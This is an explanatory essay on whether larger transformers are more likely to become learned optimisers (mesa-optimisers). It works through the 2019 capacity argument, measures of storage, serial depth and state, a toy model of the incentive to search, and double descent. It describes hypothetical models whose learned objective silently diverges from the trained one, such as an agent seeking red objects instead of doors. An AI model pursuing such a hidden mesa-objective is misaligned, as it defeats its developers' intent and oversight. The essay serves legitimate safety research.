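# Do larger models make learned optimisers more likely? The capacity argument and transformers

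## What a learned optimiser is, and what "capacity" can mean

A learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser, is a trained machine-learning model that itself carries out optimisation when it runs. Engineers train a neural network rather than writing its behaviour by hand. They choose a measure of error, called the loss, and a training process adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the loss is low. That process is usually gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches possible parameter settings for good ones. The program it finds may or may not do any searching of its own. Since 2019, some AI safety researchers have argued that programs that search become more likely as models gain capacity. Whether this holds for transformers, the networks behind today's language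 models, depends a good deal on what "optimiser" and "capacity" mean.

### Optimised and optimising

The usual vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a space of candidates (outputs, plans, strategies) for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The training process is the base optimiser, and the loss or reward it works on is the base objective. If training produces a model that is also an optimiser, that model is a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below", and the criterion it uses to choose between its candidates is its mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever training left in place because it produced good results.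 The term "mesa-optimiser" describes a network that implements an optimisation algorithm, not a smaller agent inside the network.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses a bottle cap as an example of something that isn't an optimiser. The cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search; its designer did the searching beforehand. An ordinary image classifier is similar, because training found parameters that give low error and the finished network just applies them.

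A network that receives a picture of a maze and outputs a route could work in different ways. One version might store the equivalent of a list of turns for each maze it met in training. Another might trace several routes, measure the length of each and output the shortest. The second is a mesa-optimiser, and short length is its mesa-objective. Both could give identical answers on the training mazes, so behaviour alone cannot establish that a model is a mesa-optimiser. The definition concerns internal structure. Hubinger called it "very mechanistic" in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), and contrasted it with approaches such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which attributes goals to a system wherever doing so helps to predict it. Testing on new mazes would expose the memorised list, but success there would not prove that the network searches. A heuristic, meaning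 a stored rule that maps situations to outputs without comparing alternatives, can also handle new cases. For example, a walker can get out of many unfamiliar mazes by keeping a hand on the left-hand wall.

The distinction matters because a learned optimiser could competently pursue an objective other than the one it was trained on. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in those mazes, so training could produce either objective. If the doors were then blue, an agent with the second objective would skilfully navigate to red objects instead of doors. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) makes the general point that the learned objective only has to agree with the training objective on the training data, and says the same mismatch is possible in models trained purely on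 next-word prediction.

### A strict sense and a loose one

The 2019 definition is the strict sense of the term: the model searches over candidates and scores them by an objective represented inside it. A looser sense has since become common, in which it is enough that the model's computation matches the steps of an optimisation algorithm. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, use the word this way. They trained transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences of numbers. Their hypothesis was that the network builds a small model of the sequence as it goes along, a matrix Φ that maps each item *s* to its successor, by reducing the squared error on the items seen so far:

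L<sub>t</sub>(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s<sub>t′+1</sub> − Φs<sub>t′</sub>‖², summed over t′ = 1, …, t − 1

They proved that a single simplified transformer layer, with suitable parameters and suitably arranged input, changes its data exactly as one step of gradient descent on this loss would. The transformer's parameters do not change during this step. Φ exists only in the network's activations while it processes the sequence.

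One can argue that this satisfies the strict definition, because Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms, including gradient descent, as optimisers. But in the layer that von Oswald and colleagues constructed, the objective, squared error, is only implicit in the arithmetic. The layer stores no criterion that one could swap for another while keeping the search procedure, so a different loss would need a different layer. The loss also measures only how well Φ fits the numbers in the input, so finding such a procedure in a network is only weak evidence that any network evaluates plans by their consequences. Failing to find gradient descent inside a network would not count against search either, because the network could choose a chess move by comparing a few continuations without taking a gradient step.

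Real networks may not fall cleanly on either side. The essay *Clarifying mesa optimization* points out that an attention layer, the part of a transformer that scans its input and reweights it, might technically qualify as search, which would make the label useless. The essay compares current networks to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move and relies on rules of thumb, shaped by years of slower searching, instead of running a tree search. It expects networks to contain messy stacks of such heuristics, some of them approximating parts of an optimisation algorithm, and expects optimisation to increase gradually, with no clear threshold. That seems plausible, and it makes a yes-or-no verdict on a whole model less informative. The two senses remain distinct, though, because whether a given circuit compares alternatives against a stored criterion is still a factual question, even if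 the answer is "partly".

### How a transformer runs

A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, has a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The network converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

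Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. The layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens before it, turns the matches into relevance scores, and blends the corresponding values in proportion to those scores. Ormerod (2026), in *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, describes the result as "a weighted mixture of the entire history". The second part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, then works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a large matrix of parameters, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies again. A layer processes all positions in parallel, but the second layer cannot start on a token until the first has finished with it.

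After the top layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one token. The software appends this token to the input and runs the network again. Each run is called a forward pass. Models trained to reason use the same loop to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In a standard transformer, information flows only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones, so a result computed in the top layer can get back to the bottom layer only as written text.

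### Four things called capacity

The 2019 argument is about algorithmic range, the set of algorithms that a model of a given architecture and size can represent. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the part of the 2019 work that sets out the argument, gives recurrent networks as an example of an architecture with a wide range. These networks carry information forward from step to step. Algorithmic range has no agreed unit, and when people speak of a model's capacity they often mean something easier to measure: its storage capacity (how much its parameters can hold), its serial depth (how many steps, each depending on the one before, it can take before it must produce an output) or its state (the working memory it can read and write while it runs).

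A system can have a great deal of storage and no capacity for search, as a lookup table for mazes shows. A ten-by-ten grid in which every square is either open or blocked has 2<sup>100</sup> possible layouts, about 10<sup>30</sup>, and a table with one entry per layout could give the best route through each. The table would need an astronomical amount of storage, but almost no serial steps and no working memory, because it just fetches an entry. Its algorithmic range would be one algorithm, retrieval. A search program a few dozen lines long solves all the same mazes with negligible storage, but it may have to visit up to a hundred squares in sequence and must keep a record of where it has been. Although the table reproduces the search program's behaviour perfectly, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* says it "will never be a mesa-optimizer".

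**Storage** is usually measured in bits per parameter. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates 3.5 to 3.6 for small GPT-style models, compared with an earlier estimate of about 2. At 2 bits, a model with eight billion parameters holds roughly two gigabytes. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute the assumption that storage grows linearly with size. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France), for up to 40,000 passes over the data, and looked for the narrowest network that could recall every fact. As the number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920, the required width grew only logarithmically. But these networks are tiny, and the table of token vectors, which the researchers count separately, also grew with the number of facts. For full-sized language models, parameter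 count is still the best rough guide to storage.

**Serial depth.** Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure depth by breaking a network's computation into elementary operations and finding the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the last. They have to cap the total number of operations, because without a cap any function at all has a shallow version in the form of a giant lookup table. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with L layers, width d and S tokens of text:

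depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17), with each logarithm rounded up

The number of sequential steps grows only with the logarithm of width and text length, because a computer can add numbers in pairs, all pairs at once. Adding 4,096 numbers takes twelve rounds, and adding 8,192 takes thirteen. Widening a layer therefore adds mostly parallel work.

**State.** As a transformer processes text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache and can read them when processing each new token. The cache can hold more numbers than the model has parameters. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, which comes to more than nine billion over a full context of 128,000 tokens. The model can add entries to the cache but cannot revise them.

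Qwen3-8B has a width of 4,096, and the formula gives it a depth of about 2,950 at full context. The table shows roughly how each measurable quantity changes if a designer doubles one dimension and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Parameters in the layers | Serial depth of one pass | KV cache when full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the width | × 4 | × 1.05 | × 1 to × 2 |
| Twice the layers | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
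| Twice the context | no change | × 1.01 | × 2 |

The top right cell gives a range because the number of keys and values per layer is a design choice. It can grow in proportion to the model's width, but the Qwen3 models keep it fixed as they widen. Algorithmic range has no column because nobody can quantify it. All three changes can extend it, but one cannot always substitute for another. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that for some problems, width would have to increase enormously to match the effect of a small increase in depth.

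Designers can also increase a model's depth without adding parameters. A looped transformer does this by sending its vectors through the same layers more than once before it outputs a token. The small open model *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) uses looping to raise its effective depth "under a fixed parameter budget". It runs its 22 layers twice, so it stores the weights of 22 layers but needs the KV cache of 44, according to Raschka, who writes on language-model architecture. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that their looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits per parameter, but the looped ones did much better on tasks that require combining several facts. Frontier models may already use looping. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …*, reported that OpenAI's Astra loops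 part of its network. Sheffield and colleagues quote a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the depth of the company's frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

In most model families, however, larger models mainly have more storage. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model has more than twenty times as many parameters as the smallest one, but only 40 layers compared with 28. Google's Gemma 3 models show the same pattern. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put an upper bound of 4,490 on the serial depth of the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 on that of the 27-billion one, about 2.6 times as much. These figures are not comparable with the one for Qwen3-8B from Sheffield and colleagues, who count elementary operations differently. Comparing a small language model with a large one from the same family therefore mostly tests the effect of storage. If learned search depends on taking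 many steps in sequence, such a comparison varies the relevant capacity relatively little.

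## The 2019 argument and its hidden conditions

In a single paragraph on capacity, Hubinger and colleagues argue that the more algorithms a model can represent, the more likely it is that training will be able to find a mesa-optimiser among them, "assuming the base optimizer is incentivized to do so". Much of the argument depends on that condition. They give recurrent networks and neural Turing machines, which have a separate memory they can read and write, as examples, but don't discuss transformers. They report no experiments, so their case rests on reasoning about what training is likely to find. They expected mesa-optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and thought it would be hard to recognise because researchers could see so little of what happens inside a network and had no precise general definition of an optimiser.

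The authors also hesitated over what to call the quantity that grows. The paragraph is headed "Model capacity" in the paper and "Algorithmic range" in the blog version, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*. A reader asked in the blog comments how algorithmic range differed from a model's expressivity, and suggested that a lookup table has a low range but a high capacity. One of the authors replied that they were thinking more about the kinds of general procedure a model can learn than about its number of layers, but that the two notions were "basically the same thing". The author had just switched the paper to "model capacity" to avoid confusing machine-learning researchers.

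The reader seems right about lookup tables, as the maze table showed. The new wording probably made the argument easier to misread, because "model capacity" suggests parameter count. The same reader objected that most researchers would call the advantage of recurrent networks an inductive bias. On that view, which algorithms training tends to find in a recurrent network matters more than how many the network could represent.

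### From "can represent" to "is likely to learn"

Hubinger and colleagues do not set their argument out as numbered premises, but it needs at least these:

1. A model with a wider algorithmic range can represent more algorithms that are optimisers.
2. Gradient descent can reach some of those optimisers.
3. Training favours the optimisers it can reach over the other algorithms that would do the same job.

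The premise about range is nearly true by definition, since a model that can represent every algorithm a smaller one can has at least as many optimisers available to it. By itself, a wider range only makes a learned optimiser possible. It also contains more lookup tables, more bundles of heuristics and more algorithms that do nothing useful. Suppose a small model can represent 1,000 algorithms, 10 of them optimisers, and a large one can represent a million, 1,000 of them optimisers. If training selected an algorithm at random, the chance of getting an optimiser would fall from 1% to 0.1%, even though the large model has a hundred times as many.

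Range does make a decisive difference at one point, when a model first becomes able to represent an optimiser. Beyond that point, more range raises the probability only if training can reach the new optimisers and tends to end up at them. Because the claim compares models of different sizes, both conditions must also hold as models grow. If extra capacity improves the available heuristics faster than it improves the available search procedures, a larger model could be less likely to search than a smaller one.

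### Reachability

Gradient descent makes small changes, so it can reach an algorithm only through steps that mostly improve performance. Hubinger and colleagues use "reachability" for how hard it is for training to find a given algorithm. Training may miss an excellent algorithm if the algorithms near it all perform badly. They suggest that this could be an obstacle to learned search, because much of a search procedure may have to be in place before it brings any benefit.

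In the maze example, a partly formed search procedure that generates and measures routes but cannot compare them does not lower the loss. But every small improvement to a rule such as "prefer turns that lead towards the exit" lowers it straight away. Gradient descent could spend a long time improving such rules, and the better they get, the less error remains for a search procedure to remove.

The obstacle would be smaller if search could develop piecemeal. *Clarifying mesa optimization* expects that it can, and considers it likely that current models already do some search. Comparing two routes is better than considering one, and comparing three is better than two, so each addition might improve the model's performance. But this doesn't explain how a model would start comparing routes in the first place.

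The 2019 paper lists model capacity as a key factor in reachability, but under that heading it describes only how many places training could end up, which leaves open whether gradient descent can get to them. A larger network gives gradient descent more directions to move in, which may help it get around dead ends, but also gives it more ways to reach good heuristics.

State is more clearly connected to reachability. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model which can save intermediate results and return to them has more time to finish a computation. Having to answer at once implicitly penalises slow algorithms, and search is usually slower than applying a rule. They conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest logic circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimiser. The idea is that a designer with a tight limit on running time or components will do the optimisation in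 advance and build in only the results.

### When search is worth learning

The paper's case for the incentive starts from two places where optimisation can happen. Training can tune heuristics, or the trained model can search when it runs. For noughts and crosses, a few simple rules give perfect play, so training would not favour a model that searches. Hubinger and colleagues thought that training would also favour heuristics for many of the models of their time, because developers used vastly more computation to train a model than to run it. They expected it to favour search when situations are so varied that most of them are new.

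*Risks from Learned Optimization* supports its argument with a small mathematical model. It measures optimisation power in bits, where one bit is enough to halve a set of candidates, so narrowing 1,024 candidates to one takes ten bits. An environment consists of N instances, each of which requires a completely different policy. Training supplies P bits in total, roughly proportional to the number of training steps. It uses f(x) of them to produce a trained model that can itself do x bits of optimisation each time it runs.

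The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning heuristics. Because no two instances have anything in common, training has to divide these bits between all N of them. The learned search doesn't have to be divided in this way, since the model can direct all x bits at whichever instance it faces. The optimisation power applied to each instance is therefore

total = (P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that training finds the x that makes this as large as possible, without spending more than P.

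One more bit of search takes f′(x) bits of training, which would otherwise have added f′(x)/N bits of heuristics to each instance, so search is worth extending as long as f′(x) is less than N. The paper doesn't specify f or give numbers. As an example, let P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², so that each further bit of search is harder to learn than the last. Setting f′(x) = 2x equal to N gives a best value of x = N/2, up to a limit of x = 100, where x² uses all P bits of training.

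With 10 instances, the best x is 5. Learning to search takes 25 bits, and the other 9,975 provide 997.5 bits of heuristics for each instance, for a total of 1,002.5. That is only 2.5 bits more than the total without search. With 1,000 instances, the best x would be 500, but this would take 250,000 bits, and only 10,000 are available. All of them therefore go to search, which reaches x = 100. The total is 100 bits, compared with 10 for a model that relies entirely on heuristics. Search and heuristics contribute equally at about 115 instances.

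More diversity therefore favours search in this model, and for any fixed x the heuristic term shrinks towards zero as N grows. However, the formula has no term for the size of the network. The paper supports its claim about capacity with an incentive that comes from the task. More training can also reduce the reliance on search. If P rises to 1,000,000 while N stays at 1,000, training can reach x = 500, but heuristics supply another 750 bits, or 60% of the total.

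The choice of f also matters. With f(x) = x², the first bits of search use almost no capacity, so some search is worth learning in any environment. The paper's remarks on reachability suggest that search needs a substantial amount of capacity before it works at all. If that minimum is 100 bits, search is no longer worth learning at N = 10, and becomes so only above N = 20. The formula also assumes that training can reach the best x.

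Readers of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* questioned two of the other assumptions. One objected that real tasks do not require completely distinct policies, citing OpenAI's language model GPT-2, which did well at many tasks using the same policy of predicting the next word. If a tenth of the tuning helps with every instance and only the rest has to be divided among them, the formula's best x for 1,000 instances falls from 100 to about 5, and heuristics supply more than 99% of the total. Language seems a clear case of shared structure, since grammar and common knowledge are useful in almost any document. The paper also concedes that N is vague, because one can divide an environment into instances at different levels.

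The other disputed assumption is that f does not depend on N. The paper justified this by saying that optimisation is a general algorithm which looks much the same in any environment. The reader who had asked about algorithmic range called this "blatantly false" for any practical optimiser, because useful search relies on knowledge of the problem. For example, finding the longest path through a network of links is hard in general, but easy if the links run one way and never form a loop. One author agreed that f would vary somewhat, but suspected that environments differ mostly in how much optimisation they need. The reader had the opposite intuition, and they did not resolve the disagreement. It matters because if the amount of training needed to learn search rose in proportion to N, the best amount of search would no longer depend on diversity, as long as enough training was available.

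Hubinger and colleagues offer other reasons why training might favour optimisers. A search procedure can be a compressed form of a complicated policy. People also optimise, so a model that has to predict people may need machinery for reasoning about optimisation, which it could then reuse. This second reason would apply particularly to language models, since people wrote most of their training text. A commenter objected that a system that can reason about photosynthesis cannot thereby photosynthesise. The comparison isn't quite fair, because optimisation is a computation and photosynthesis is not. The commenter's other example, arithmetic, is harder to dismiss, since a network might represent facts about arithmetic without using the same circuits to calculate.

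Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a different argument in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (August 2019). Shah guessed, very tentatively, that there was about a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence within two decades and a 30–40% chance that it would come from essentially current techniques. If both happened, Shah thought it about 70% likely that the system would be a mesa-optimiser. Shah reasoned that gradient descent is simple and inefficient, so a system capable of sophisticated learning would need a better learning process inside it. This argument depends on how advanced the system is rather than how many algorithms its architecture can represent. It applies most directly to learned learning algorithms, which may not compare plans at all.

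### Storage and run-time computation

The toy model relates to network size only through a footnote, where Hubinger and colleagues say that x must have some maximum because the learned algorithm has limited computing power. They do not add a corresponding limit on how much tuning the parameters can hold. Adding one goes beyond their model, but it allows storage and run-time computation to vary separately.

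Let C be the number of bits of tuned heuristics that the parameters can store, and suppose that the network can do at most 20 bits of search per run. A search that tries candidates blindly needs about a million of them to achieve 20 bits, and about 10<sup>30</sup> to achieve 100, so a limit of this order is not especially strict. (A search with good heuristics to guide it gets more out of each candidate.) The quantity to maximise becomes

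total = min(P − f(x), C) / N + x, with x no greater than 20

With 10 instances and the same P and f as before, setting C = 2,000 means that training supplies far more optimisation power than the parameters can store. Search can use the surplus without taking anything from heuristics, so the best x is the maximum, 20. Each instance gets 200 bits from heuristics and 20 from search, 220 in total. If C = 10,000, the parameters can store everything that training supplies, so any optimisation power used for search is lost to heuristics, and the best x drops to 5. The network with more storage searches less but performs much better, with a total of 1,002.5 bits per instance.

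| Instances (N) | Storage limit (C) | Run-time limit | Best x | Bits from heuristics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 20 | 20 | 200 | 220 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 20 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 80 | 80 | 200 | 280 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 20 | 20 | 9.6 | 29.6 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

More storage therefore favours heuristics and more run-time computation favours search, but only under certain conditions. With these numbers, more storage reduces the amount of search only if there are fewer than 40 instances. Even with 10 instances, the drop from 20 bits to 5 happens only as C rises from 9,600 to 9,975, when the parameters can hold nearly everything training can provide. Raising the run-time limit makes no difference if the network was not already using all the computation it was allowed, as in the second row.

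The extended model also leaves out the space that a search procedure takes up. A network too small to hold one could not search, so a little more storage might make search possible, and a lot more might make it unnecessary. Nobody has measured P, f or N for a language model, and developers usually increase parameters, training and the variety of data together. The table therefore cannot predict what happens to real models, but it does show that more capacity has no single effect on the incentive to search, even under all the original model's assumptions.

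A transformer has a fairly strict run-time limit, because it does a fixed amount of computation for each token in a given context, whichever algorithm it has learned. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 essay, argues that this weakens the case for mesa-optimisation. Search has an advantage if training favours short programs regardless of how long they run. In modern deep learning, the essay argues, the computation is fixed and the pressure for short programs is not strong, so search has to outperform any heuristics that could use the same computation.

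*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* also questions the comparison with evolution, the usual example of an optimiser that produced optimisers. Evolution had to pass its designs through a genome of limited size, whereas gradient descent sets every parameter of a very large network directly. The essay allows that search could still be favoured in some domains. A later addition notes a reply from John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, that search would also be favoured by heuristics that work across many problems and by its recursive structure, in which solving a problem involves solving smaller ones. Both would make search more useful for a given amount of computation, so they address the essay's objection. How far they support the 2019 argument depends on how much of such a procedure a network can fit into one forward pass, or spread over many passes by writing out a chain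 of thought.

### Would a larger model stop searching?

The most direct challenge to the capacity claim came in a comment on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*. The post had suggested that a network without built-in tree search would plausibly have to learn something like it to play chess well. The commenter replied that with enough time and space, the network could become a lookup table containing perfect play. It could also learn a very large set of heuristics that played well long before that point, given something like all the computing resources in the world. The authors added a footnote limiting their claim to reasonable computational constraints.

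The two sides then turned to AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess, Go and shogi, which combines a learned neural network with a tree search that its programmers wrote by hand. One author believed that the network alone played at about the level of an International Master, strong but not superhuman. The author suspected that the network already did some search internally and would have to do more to match the full system. The commenter was willing to bet that a larger network would keep improving without the tree search. If the current network did perform something like a tree search, the commenter added, one could "make the model larger and run the same training process" and that internal search would disappear.

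This reverses the capacity claim. As in the first two rows of the table, additional storage lets heuristics take over work that search had been doing. The author replied that heuristics do fairly well in a diverse environment, adding some optimisation does better, and more optimisation does better still. Both could be right about performance, since a larger network might benefit from search and still gain more from another million heuristics.

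Another reason the commenter doubted that learned search would be useful was that search generalises well only if the searcher can work out its options, where each would lead and how good the results would be. AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules of its games, so its tree search always predicted the next position correctly. The leading systems for the video games Dota and StarCraft did not use AlphaZero's approach. The commenter thought that training did most of the optimisation in those systems, but allowed that their networks might contain learned search that nobody could see. The condition is a serious constraint on the incentive premise, because a network that learns to search must also learn a model of the consequences that is accurate enough to make searching worthwhile.

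Another participant gave a counterexample to the general claim that heuristics are enough for any level of performance. It is a game that starts with an empty string of text. Two players take turns adding A or B to the end of the string, which is replaced with its SHA-256 hash after each move. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that converts any input into 256 bits with no discernible pattern, so changing one letter of the input changes the output unpredictably. The first player wins if the first bit is 1 after ten turns. No known rule of thumb identifies the better move, so the only way to find it seems to be to compute where each continuation leads.

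In this form the game doesn't quite prove the point, because it always starts from the same string. Only 1,023 positions require a move, so a small table could hold the best move for each. The participant also suggested a one-player version that starts from a random string, which works much better. A 256-bit string gives about 10<sup>77</sup> starting positions, far too many to store. A player who chooses blindly wins half the time, while one who can test ten different sequences of moves wins about 99.9% of the time.

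The commenter agreed and explained that the claim about heuristics applied to "realistic" tasks, which the commenter did not yet know how to define. Later the commenter wondered whether a network might do somewhat better than chance at the random version even without memorising it. That seems unlikely unless the network learns to compute the hash function. A circuit that computes SHA-256 almost correctly does no better than guessing, so gradient descent has no gradual improvement to follow. Training would strongly favour a search procedure for this game if it reached one, but it almost certainly never would. The game therefore shows that heuristics cannot always replace search, but it is not a task on which a larger network would learn to search.

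The participants did not settle which tasks are realistic. One suggestion was machine learning itself, which seems hard to do without search. The commenter replied that people and trained networks both learn reasonably well without searching, depending on how loosely one defines search. The other participant described watching a child play logic puzzles. The child started each new kind of puzzle with trial and error, backing out of dead ends, and with practice recognised solutions earlier, sometimes on sight. When the puzzles became harder or changed in kind, the trial and error returned. The commenter accepted that this was search, but thought it depended on knowing the rules well enough to simulate the moves, which people in most situations do not.

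## Whether larger models prefer simpler solutions

The 2019 paper also makes an argument about size that points the opposite way. Hubinger and colleagues describe a mesa-optimiser as a compressed policy, because training only has to encode how to search for good actions, not the right action for every situation. They add that a model's size puts a hard limit on the complexity of what it can represent, so training will "squeeze out" as much performance as it can within that limit, which favours compressed policies. By this reasoning, a smaller model should be more likely to search, since it has less room for anything else. The remark about size appears in the same paragraph as the claim that more capacity makes mesa-optimisers more likely.

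Suppose the training data contains 1,000 mazes and the route through each takes 50 bits to store, so memorising them all takes 50,000 bits. A search program that finds a route through any maze takes 10,000. A network with room for 5,000 bits can hold neither, only 100 stored routes or some rough rules. A network with room for 20,000 bits can hold the program but not all the routes. A network with room for a million bits can hold either, so the limit on size no longer favours the program. Anything that favours search in the largest network must come from inductive bias, meaning whatever makes training produce one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well.

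Hubinger and colleagues expected almost every training process to have some bias towards simplicity, even without a tight limit on size. Developers sometimes add an explicit penalty on large parameters, and neural networks tend to fit simple functions even without one. If the bias is strong enough, they suggest, training on a single long maze could produce a program that solves all mazes, because that program is shorter than a list of the turns in the one maze. The main question for the capacity argument is then whether larger networks retain such a bias.

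### Double descent

The best-known evidence on this question comes from double descent, a pattern in how error changes with model size. According to traditional statistics, error on new data falls at first as a model grows, then rises as the model begins to fit noise in its training data. In double descent, the error then falls again as the model keeps growing.

Fitting a curve to ten slightly inaccurate measurements shows how this can happen. A polynomial with three coefficients cannot pass through all ten points, so it follows the general trend. Extra coefficients bring the curve closer to the measurements, including their errors. With ten coefficients, exactly one curve passes through every point, and it often swings wildly between them. This is the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model is just large enough to fit its training data perfectly. With a hundred coefficients, infinitely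 many curves pass through all the points, and a training procedure that favours small coefficients can pick one that swings much less.

*Double Descent Demystified* shows the spike at the threshold in ordinary linear regression on real data, including life expectancy and California house prices. Neural networks behave similarly. *Deep Double Descent* (2019) describes training ResNet18, an image-recognition network, on small photographs in which 15% of the labels were noise. As the researchers widened the network's layers, the error on new photographs peaked when the network was just large enough to fit the training set.

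The threshold depends on the data and the training as well as the model. Hubinger's *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* (2019) explains that more data raises the size or training time needed for a perfect fit. In one case, four and a half times as much data increased the test loss because the model no longer reached the threshold. The same research found double descent in transformers trained to translate between languages.

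OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the same research on the company's site, offers the intuition that effectively one model fits the data at the threshold, and forcing it to fit a few wrong labels ruins its overall structure. Beyond the threshold, many models fit, some of them good, and gradient descent tends to find the good ones, though the researchers did not know why.

### Hubinger's reply

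Evan Hubinger, the lead author of the 2019 paper, argued in *Inductive biases stick around* (evhub, 2019) that double descent answers the worry about size, because it suggests that larger models can be simpler than smaller ones. Two models with zero training error fit the training data equally well, so if the larger one does better on new data, the difference must come from inductive bias. If that bias roughly favours simplicity, the larger model has found a simpler solution. In the maze example, the million-bit network would still learn the 10,000-bit program, because training would favour it over the 50,000-bit table.

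A larger model has more parameters, so its simplicity must be measured in some other way. Hubinger considered Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. He doubted that larger networks have lower Kolmogorov complexity, because their parameters contain a lot of noise, but he suspected that they would if only the "essential complexity" could be counted.

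The reply explains how pressure towards compression could survive in a large model, but it doesn't show that the compressed solution would be a search. In mazes where keeping a hand on the left-hand wall works, a bias towards short descriptions would favour that rule over a route-finding program, which is much longer. Hubinger also inferred simplicity from performance, reasoning that if two hypotheses fit equally well, the one that generalises better must be simpler. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, started instead from the premise that larger models are more complex and concluded that something strange must be going on in double descent. Deciding between them requires a measure of simplicity that doesn't rely on test performance.

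Later research supplies some. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains double descent through soft inductive biases, which make some solutions preferable without ruling any out. Wilson's main example is a polynomial with many coefficients w<sub>j</sub>, trained on

loss = error on the data + Σ γ<sup>j</sup>w<sub>j</sub>², with γ greater than 1

The penalty grows with the power j, so the model fits a straight line if the data lie on one and uses higher powers only when the data require them. Adding coefficients makes the model more flexible but doesn't force it to use them.

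Wilson connects this with a mathematical guarantee. For errors between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where n is the number of independent training examples and K is the number of bits needed to describe the trained model, given its architecture. The number of parameters does not appear. With a million examples, a model that compresses to 100,000 bits has a second term of about 0.19. If a model with ten times as many parameters compresses to 50,000 bits, its second term is about 0.13, so the guarantee is tighter for the larger model.

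According to Wilson, larger networks often compress to smaller files after training. They also have fewer effective parameters, meaning directions in which a change would noticeably raise the loss. This may be because flat regions, where many nearby parameter settings work about equally well, take up a larger share of parameter space as networks grow. In some experiments, researchers drew parameters at random until they found a low loss, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as ones trained by stochastic gradient descent. This suggests that much of the bias towards simple solutions comes from the architecture and not from the path training takes. Wilson still considers it an open question whether this bias is stronger in larger models.

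This supports Hubinger's reply better than double descent alone does. But a small file can contain heuristics or a search procedure, and none of these measures distinguishes between the two.

### What kind of simplicity?

A reader called samsamoa objected to Hubinger's post that double descent appears only when developers train for far longer than necessary. If they stop once performance on held-out data stops improving, larger models do steadily better and there is no peak in error. Hubinger accepted this, but thought double descent was still evidence that larger models are better both because they can fit more data and because they have better inductive biases. Samsamoa suspected that both factors improve smoothly across the whole range of model sizes.

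Hubinger's conclusion doesn't require a peak, but his evidence depends on both models fitting the training data perfectly. If neither does, the larger one may do better on new data simply because it has learned more, so its advantage is little evidence that it found a simpler solution.

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, explain the peak by how quickly networks learn different patterns. They trained small transformers to divide whole numbers modulo 97 (arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours). As width increased, the loss on new problems after 400,000 training steps fell, rose sharply around the point where the networks fitted their training examples, and fell again. The same sequence occurred over time in a single network. In their account, a network quickly learns some useful heuristics and then a set of memorised answers that generalise badly, but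 a slower pattern that generalises well eventually takes over. Earlier work they cite removed double descent by adjusting how fast different layers learned.

If extra width acts like extra training time, as they propose, larger models could reach solutions that smaller ones would not. That would support the link the 2019 paper draws between a model's capacity and the solutions it can reach. However, division modulo 97 does not require comparing alternatives, so the experiment shows this only for a general procedure, not for search.

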